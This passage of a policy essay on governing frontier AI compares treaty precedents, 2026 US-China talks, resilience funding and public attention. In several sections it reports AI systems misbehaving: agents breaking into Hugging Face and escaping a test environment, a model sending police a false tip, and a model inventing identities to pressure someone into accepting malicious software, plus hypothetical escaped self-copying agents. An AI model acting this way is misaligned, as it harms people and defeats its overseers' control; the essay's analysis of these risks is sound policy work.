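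The historical examples are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Chinese Nationalist and Communist troops fought each other that year despite their truce. Venice, which had joined Spain against the Ottomans in 1571, made a separate peace with them two years later. These partners usually united only when the enemy was an immediate threat, whereas a coalition against superintelligence would have to act before the danger was obvious and might have to last for decades. It would also have to restrain its own members' companies. MIRI acknowledges that superintelligence is not an external threat like a hostile state, and expects the danger to become clearer with time.

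### Sabotage, a slower timetable and new institutions

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that deterrence could stop countries from seeking dominance through AI. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. A country that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance. The three argue that such threats already exist and that governments should make them more predictable, for example by agreeing on how sabotage might escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

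Deterrence by sabotage has the major advantage of requiring no treaty or trust between countries. But a training run that could produce a decisive advantage may look like any other, whereas a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. A country might therefore wait too long for proof, or act early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. As algorithms improve, dangerous projects may also become small enough to hide. Even if the threat works, it only prevents one country from pulling ahead. Countries that advanced at the same speed could all reach superintelligence without having solved alignment.

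Plan A, the delay that the United States and China agree on in the scenario *AI 2040*, is closer to MIRI's treaty, but AI keeps improving during the delay. Members would therefore share in large gains, which would give them more reason to stay in the agreement than under MIRI's plan. However, inspectors would have a harder job because they would have to judge which advances were safe enough to allow, a judgement that MIRI's upper limit would not require. MIRI sets no date for lifting its restrictions, which would last until researchers had, among other things, a record of several years of solving alignment problems.

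Other proposals are modelled on existing international bodies. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect data centres and report violations, but it could not force a government to admit its inspectors. A joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would let members build advanced AI together instead of racing each other, though non-members could still develop it on their own. A panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would give governments a shared assessment of the evidence, but they would not have to act on it.

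The IAEA's experience also shows that inspectors can miss a weapons programme if they may check only what a country declares. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme while they regularly checked its declared material. The agency then sought wider powers to investigate undeclared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. An international AI agency would need the power to look for undeclared chips from the start, and its members would need a plan for responding to a country that expelled inspectors and left the agreement.

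### What made the ozone treaty work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest precedent for a treaty that restricts a profitable technology. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, and in 1985 a British team reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They then strengthened the treaty several times, until it required rich countries to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

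Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country that refused would lose customers and suppliers. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, because of this restriction, once enough countries had joined, the others did better by joining too. The Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members did not risk having to comply while most of the market stayed outside.

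Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries got ten extra years to comply with limits on CFCs and, from 1990, money for new equipment from a fund that richer countries paid into. China and India joined soon afterwards. Substitutes also made it easier to comply. Most were not yet on sale in 1987, but the limits assured companies that there would be a market for them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had announced its support for international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the substitutes.

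| | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the danger | Measured loss of ozone | Break-ins by AI agents, but no agreed measure of the risk of losing control |
| Trade measures | A ban on trade with non-members | Possible, because few companies make advanced chips |
| Payments to poorer countries | A permanent fund and extra time | No such fund |
| Substitutes | New chemicals for most uses | Existing models and specialised AI, but nothing that offers what companies hope to gain from superintelligence |
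| Importance to producers | A small part of the largest producer's business | Nearly the whole business of some companies |
| Military value | Little | Potentially decisive |
| Effect of one violation | Slower recovery | Possibly catastrophe |

The main advantage for an AI treaty is the concentrated chip industry, which would make trade measures effective. Governments could also set up a fund. Without a good substitute for advanced AI, however, companies would resist a treaty far more than DuPont resisted limits on CFCs.

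The Montreal Protocol also survived cheating, which an AI treaty might not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again, and the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. If someone secretly trained a superintelligence for that long, there might be no time to correct the violation.

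### The atomic plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was a more ambitious attempt to control a technology, and it failed. It built on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the US government. They concluded that inspections alone would not work, because a country could use the same uranium and much of the same machinery for power stations or bombs, and inspectors would have to guess which it intended. They therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines. A country that opened a secret mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

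MIRI's limit on chips outside monitored facilities follows similar reasoning. Inspectors would not have to prove that someone with 1,000 hidden chips meant to train a dangerous model, since hiding them would already be a violation.

Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. This mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States and its friends had a majority on most UN bodies. The Soviet Union would also have had to open its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The Soviets demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first, which would have disarmed the United States before inspections could reassure it. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland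 abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a different order of steps. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Soviet scientists were already working on one when Baruch presented the plan. Treaties that limited nuclear weapons came only after both sides had them and could monitor each other by satellite.

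An AI treaty would face the same dispute about who goes first. The United States may want China to open its data centres before American companies stop training, while China may fear that inspections will expose its weaknesses and a halt will make the American lead permanent. They could reduce the problem by taking small, simultaneous steps, such as each declaring one large data centre and letting the other inspect it. They would also have to decide who could punish either country for breaking the treaty. They have an advantage over the negotiators of 1946 because they already know how to look for large construction sites from space.

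### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. They held a dialogue on it during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The newspaper calls this their first, although officials from the two countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later in September 2026, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

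The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and that the Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House's name therefore does not mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), citing someone involved in the negotiations, suggests that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a serious risk. They would then decide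 which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country does not report one. The account also calls for more countries to have a say.

Deciding what to report is hard because a useful warning about an escaped AI agent might reveal how it got out and what it could do, which a rival could exploit. Each government also depends on its companies to notice and admit such incidents. But a reporting channel would build some trust with little effort, and it fits the first stage of MIRI's plan. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results since.

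Trump and Xi reached a separate understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The understanding would arguably allow a commander to approve an AI's recommendations within seconds.

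At the same summit, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but much of what he proposes would spread AI further. In July he urged countries to adopt open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Open-source AI would help poorer countries catch up, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. China has shown some interest in restrictions. Gulf News reports that it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in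 Miami.

United Nations bodies can discuss AI, but none can restrain it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, similar to a small IPCC for AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may summarise evidence but not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

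Middle powers, the countries below the two AI superpowers in influence, have mostly worked on standards and research. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, deals mainly with human rights and democracy and lets states exempt national security. Britain, Japan, Canada and others belong to a network of government institutes that develop ways to test advanced models. None of these initiatives limits how capable a model may become.

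ControlAI's leaders have argued that middle powers could form a coalition and put economic pressure on any country, even a superpower, that kept trying to build superintelligence. The chip industry gives some of them leverage. If the Netherlands stopped supplying and servicing ASML's machines, chipmakers everywhere would soon struggle to expand. But ASML depends on American components, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all rely on the United States for their defence. They would probably find it easier to help enforce an agreement between the United States and China than to impose one on both.

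## Preparing society to withstand AI disasters

A law or treaty that slowed the leading AI companies might not prevent a disaster, because a thief could steal a dangerous model or a careless developer could publish one. Societies can make themselves harder to hurt by repairing software, storing protective masks and rehearsing emergencies, none of which requires restricting AI developers. More of this work would fall to hospitals, water companies and local councils than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

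*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. The paper argues that relying only on restricting AI capabilities and their spread becomes less practical as AI gets cheaper to build. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. Removing virology from a model's knowledge, for example, makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

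### From an attempted attack to a pandemic

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restraint acts on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three, through avoidance (making the dangerous use harder or less attractive), defence (keeping that use from causing the initial harm) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards). Their examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control, but the steps fit a biological attack just as well.

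Suppose a small group asks an AI model to help it start an epidemic. The model can give advice, but the group still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. To prevent the attack, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers, and laboratories can keep track of dangerous samples. If the group releases a pathogen anyway, clean indoor air and good masks can reduce the number of people it infects. Once people are ill, doctors have to notice the outbreak, isolate patients and develop a treatment or vaccine, while other workers keep the water and electricity running.

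The remedy depends heavily on speed. If 100 people catch the disease at first and cases double every four days, there will be about 12,800 cases after four weeks and 1.6 million after eight. With a monitoring system that raised the alarm after four weeks instead of eight, doctors would face an outbreak 128 times smaller.

The effects of the three kinds of measure also multiply, so if each halved the expected number of deaths, together they would cut it to an eighth. The actual protection would probably be weaker, because a group skilled enough to get past the screening is also more likely to overcome the later defences. Most of these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted even if no attack came.

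### Who is paying for resilience

Britain announced one of the larger public programmes in October 2026. The items listed in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* add up to about £620 million. A little under half is for biosecurity and cyber defence, and £120 million is for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Much of the rest, such as £60 million for companies working on robotics and manufacturing, has little to do with disasters.

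AI companies have promised larger sums, but mostly in the form of their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits, model access and technical support to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's billion dollars for cyber defence is likewise subsidised access to its tools, *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (The News International, 2026) reports. The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the foundation's resilience work, describes the plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

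| Programme | Announced sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| British biosecurity initiative (CNA) | £165 million | Public money, including £100 million for the lab |
| British cyber defence projects (CNA) | £130 million | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the lab (Stan) | up to £200 million | Credits, access and technical help |
| OpenAI's cyber defence commitment (The News International) | $1 billion | Subsidised access to OpenAI's tools |
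| OpenAI Foundation (Zaremba) | $25 billion | A pledge for resilience and medical research "in the years ahead" |

Paul, in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, reaches the £300 million figure by adding AI credits to the public money. The credits are useful because the laboratory would otherwise have to pay for the AI it uses, but they cost the company less than their list price and can't buy masks or pay nurses. The government did not name a director, a site or a starting date when it announced the lab.

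The OpenAI Foundation has also yet to spend most of its $25 billion. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year for all its programmes. By about June it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba's priorities include outbreak detection, protective equipment and machines that clean indoor air. These are sensible choices because they work against diseases nobody has identified yet. A reusable respirator costs roughly $30, so equipping ten million people who keep hospitals, power and food supplies running would cost about $300 million, more than twice as much as those first grants.

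Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A strict pause on frontier AI would probably shrink that stake, reducing one of the largest sources of money for resilience.

Some company programmes are already in use. Since May 2026, OpenAI has given vetted developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an international vaccine coalition is using the model in its work on a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine.

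### Repairs, reports and rehearsals

AI is already finding software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's technology helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and 32 British government services went offline while staff dealt with them. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported no known successful attacks through the flaws. The British government says it has used AI to find 500 previously unknown flaws in the public sector.

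Finding a software flaw is easier than fixing it. In a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted but repaired only 68%. A repair then has to reach every affected machine, and a hospital may put off an update that would interrupt its equipment. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to work out what the flaw was.

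Incident reports help others learn from a failure, but the new American state laws set reporting deadlines of three days or more, which is long compared with how quickly an AI agent can act. Public records are also incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, so it contains only what journalists noticed and thought worth reporting.

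Governments can also rehearse their response to AI disasters. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises in which officials and companies worked through attacks involving AI systems, and then published a guide to sharing information in such a crisis. But exercises are of little use if nobody acts on the results. In October 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. It showed that the country was not ready, and many of the recommended improvements were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

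### What company safety policies leave out

Frontier companies publish policies that set out which capabilities would make them tighten security or withhold a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies deal mainly with prevention and assume that it will succeed. Even a safeguard that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent uses.

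The policies also treat each danger separately. Mengesha finds no clear plan for a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to make itself smarter. Companies do not know how cloud providers, regulators and competitors would react, and they might have to discuss this for the first time during a crisis.

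Mengesha looks to other fields for solutions. In the United States, each type of critical infrastructure has a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for electricity, that keeps companies and officials in regular contact. It is less clear which agency should lead on AI, because an escaped agent could attack banks, hospitals and power stations on the same day.

The International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious disease outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it might be an international emergency. A similar rule for AI could make companies report an incident before they understood what had gone wrong. But the WHO can't punish a government that reports late, and an AI regulator would need that power.

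The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for nuclear events, from 0 to 7, so that officials abroad can quickly understand how serious one is. The first rating can be wrong. Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. AI incidents would be harder to rate, because a model that has escaped but hurt nobody might score low for damage and still be extremely dangerous.

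Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Suppose a model escapes. The AI company plans to alert the government once the cloud provider's records confirm the escape. The cloud provider will release those records only on a government order, and the government will issue an order only after an alert from the company. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but nobody would act. The registry would reveal this while there was still time to change the plans.

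Companies have reasons to resist filing a precise plan, since it limits their freedom in a crisis and may expose weaknesses, while the benefits go mostly to others. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Nobody has tried the registry, and a company could still file a plan that looked better than its actual preparations.

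### Resilience instead of restraint?

Mengesha thinks prevention should still come first where extinction is at stake, while Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They restated their case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's unforeseeable dangers justify extraordinary regulation.

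Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck for AI, although MIRI's draft treaty treats advanced chips as one. They write that models anyone can download are only months behind the best, so restrictions give society little extra time unless governments make them increasingly intrusive. A society that relied on restrictions would also be badly exposed if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train. Resilience spreads defences across many places, so one failure matters less.

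Their main historical evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited greatly from these tools because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. The transition was rough, though, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

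Narayanan and Kapoor want strong justification for measures that anticipate harm without clear evidence, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. Their objection to burdening people who are not directly responsible is convincing when a criminal misuses a company's product, but much less so for the Hugging Face break-in two months after their essay, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

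They also explain that governments have done so little because resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, which the United States does badly. They call company efforts important but insufficient, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find and fix software flaws. But a government that can't organise better security for its hospitals can't safely rely on resilience as its main defence.

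### When the attacker is smarter than the defenders

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. They also expect AI to surpass people in every strategically important activity. An attacker has to find only one gap in a society's defences, and a superintelligence might find gaps nobody had imagined. It could also attack the defences, many of which will run on AI.

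Resilience usually improves through experience. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, and checks whether it worked. Societies made cars and electricity safer in roughly this way, over decades in which accidents killed many people. But this method fails if the first serious mistake leaves no survivors to learn from it.

Defenders could use AI too, and might have far more computing power than an escaped system. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can examine an AI's inner workings for signs of deception. But defenders would need an AI they could trust, which brings back the problem of alignment. Ordinary defences could still help against a system only somewhat more capable than people. Secure computers would be harder for it to hijack, and DNA suppliers could refuse its orders.

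| Harm | What resilience could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by criminals using AI | Prevent many and restore services quickly | Poorer organisations repair flaws slowly |
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Detect it early and save many lives | A fast-spreading disease could outrun new vaccines |
| Escaped agents about as capable as human hackers | Deny them computers and money | Copies may survive unnoticed |
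| Gradual handover of decisions to AI | Keep people in charge of important decisions | Organisations that hand over more may win business |
| A hostile superintelligence | Perhaps delay it | It may find gaps that defenders cannot foresee |

Some resilience measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition between AI developers because these prevent a few companies from becoming single points of failure. They concede that such policies might have this effect, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better public health carry no such risk, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support them together.

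### Competition for money and attention

Restricting AI development need not take much public money away from preparing for disasters, because forbidding a training run costs a government far less than protecting a country's hospitals. Climate policy offers some evidence that governments can do both, since they have paid for adaptation while also cutting emissions. Adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite.

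A greater problem is that resilience can draw attention away from restricting AI. Companies have good reason to prefer resilience, since it brings them customers and doesn't restrict their research. In March 2026 Altman called for a "resilience-style approach" to safety and said that no company could deal with the new threats alone (Business Today, *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*). He is right about that, but a company can still decide how quickly to add to those threats. The British government rejected a ban on superintelligence in September and announced its security package in October. There is no evidence that it offered the package as a substitute for a ban, but a minister under pressure to restrict AI can now point to the package's funding.

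Resilience also takes time, which restraint could provide. If a company gives defenders access to a new model months before everyone else, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Building laboratories takes much longer. Britain is spending £1 billion on a biosecurity centre at Weybridge, mainly for animal diseases. The Independent's *New biosecurity centre to tackle pandemics and animal disease gets £1bn funding* reports that it should be fully operational in 2033–34, at least six years after Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers.

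## How attention fades and how an effort is kept going

A treaty on superintelligence might have to last for decades, but public attention seldom lasts that long. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent and then fades from view, usually while much of it remains unsolved.

The cycle has five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, specialists know that something is wrong but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms people, but they are confident that they can solve the problem quickly if they try. In the third, they realise how much a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the problem. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer issue alarms them. In the last, the post-problem stage,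 the issue attracts only occasional attention, but agencies and laws created in the second stage often survive.

Downs expected this pattern when a problem harms only a minority, when a majority or a powerful few benefit from its causes, and when it is too dull to stay in the news. Loss of control over AI has harmed few people so far, and many people profit from AI or enjoy using it. But rogue AI agents are not dull, so the subject may stay in the news longer.

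American environmental policy followed much of the cycle. High Country News' *Environment beyond easy answers* complained that people who called the environment a high priority were unwilling to share the cost. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that Americans later largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems but continued to support environmental protection. By then the United States had an environmental agency and strong laws on air and water, which did not need constant public attention. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, reports that government organisations are most active when public concern peaks or just afterwards, so the best period for creating such bodies is short.

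### Why some disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as potential focusing events, which by his definition are also fairly rare and become known to officials and the public at the same time. As in Kingdon's account, the results depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law 17 months later.

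The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody, but its launch on 4 October 1957 changed American policy within a year. Congress created NASA and put federal money into science teaching, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Supporters of federal aid for education had sought it for years, and after Sputnik they could present it as a matter of defence.

The murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 did much less to change federal law. Around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, and President Obama supported a bill to extend them. Four months after the shooting, the bill won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed.

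A law restraining AI companies would resemble gun control more than the response to Sputnik, because it would take something away from organised opponents rather than spend money that many people want. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they too will be short of 60. Sputnik also led to a race, and if a Chinese AI model shocked Americans in the same way, Congress would probably respond by helping American companies go faster.

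### The months after the 2026 break-ins

In January 2026, before the break-ins, Fox News found that 59% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In early October, The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of both questions. The questions differ too much for the 12-point gap to reliably measure the incidents' effect, but concern clearly had not disappeared after three months.

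The economy was still voters' main concern in the midterm elections, with about four in ten naming it the most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

New disclosures kept AI in the news. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a false tip about an unsolved murder, which an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July and the company disclosed in October. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that during a test Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious software. The public learned of both incidents from the company, months after they happened. If companies stopped publishing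 such reports, attention might fade even if the incidents continued, which is another reason to make reporting compulsory.

Members of Congress responded by introducing dozens of AI bills by mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports. But the window for passing one before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus that will investigate AI failures as they happen. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports. On 4 December there was still no consensus on the core of a law, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst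 harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

It is too early to call this a failure. Congress took 11 months to pass the education law after Sputnik and 17 months to pass the oil law after the Exxon Valdez. At the same speed, an AI law would pass between June and December 2027. Supporters will have to keep people interested in the subject until then. They will be competing with stories such as the scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage, which has already drawn much of Congress's attention to chip exports.

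### Can campaigners rely on warning shots?

Some campaigners expect events to persuade people that they are right. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which has just launched a campaign to halt frontier AI, modelled on the nuclear freeze. He told the Associated Press that the position of those who want AI to develop unchecked is "going to break dramatically". Amodei's change of mind supports this hope, because he cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

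*Will there be warning shots?*, which MIRI wrote for If Anyone Builds It in August 2025, argues that a disaster caused by a superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn from it, so any useful warning must come from a weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a warning. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Smaller warnings may also make later ones seem less newsworthy.

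MIRI adds that engineers can learn from a disaster only if they understand their technology well enough. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could identify the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

MIRI's main example of a wasted warning is Covid-19. Nobody knows for certain whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but the mere possibility was a strong reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Five years after the pandemic began, there was still no worldwide ban, though the US government had moved to stop paying for the riskiest work.

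The events of 2026 partly contradict MIRI, which had described the response to earlier warnings as "a collective shrug". This time companies paused some training and senators drafted bills, but people drew very different lessons from the break-in. In *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), a former software developer writes that the break-in disturbed him because the models had escaped a test environment he would have assumed was isolated. He remains unconvinced by predictions of doom and asks for help for workers. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had panicked.

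MIRI wants people in government to be ready before the next warning. It gives the example of officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so. The example shows how much prepared people can achieve, but also that they can use a shock to justify something largely unrelated to it. Campaigners who used a minor AI accident to pass a ban might lose support once the public looked more closely.

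### What people kept doing during Covid-19

Even people who accept a danger may tire of protecting themselves against it. Anna Petherick, Rafael Goldszmidt and colleagues looked for such fatigue in surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020 (*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue*, 2021). As time went on, people reported keeping their distance from others slightly less and wearing masks more. Staying away from friends becomes harder with every month, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. New rules on masks probably explain part of the difference too, and people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately.

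A slowdown in AI would strain companies more than households, because companies would give up more potential profit with every month of delay. Security checks, incident reports and outside evaluations are more like wearing a mask in a pandemic, a relatively small burden once it is routine. A years-long effort should therefore rely on such routines where possible and put costlier restrictions into law, so that companies do not have to decide every month whether to follow them.

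### Measures that outlast their reason

Governments can also continue emergency measures for too long. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grows during wars and depressions and then shrinks, but not to its former size. People get used to its new powers, and agencies and the groups they serve defend those powers. For example, employers still deduct income tax from wages, a practice Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the Second World War. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

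Higgs's account works less well for measures that annoy almost everyone. The United States, for example, ended most rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War. A pause on frontier AI would have rich opponents, so it may be more likely to end too early than too late. Powers to monitor chips and researchers are a greater concern, because security agencies might find other uses for them.

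A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act would have used one to limit its override of state AI laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But legislators can renew a law without much thought. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Independent reviewers with access to secret records could lead legislators to consider renewal more carefully, if the reviewers had to publish their findings before the vote.

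### An exit condition for a pause

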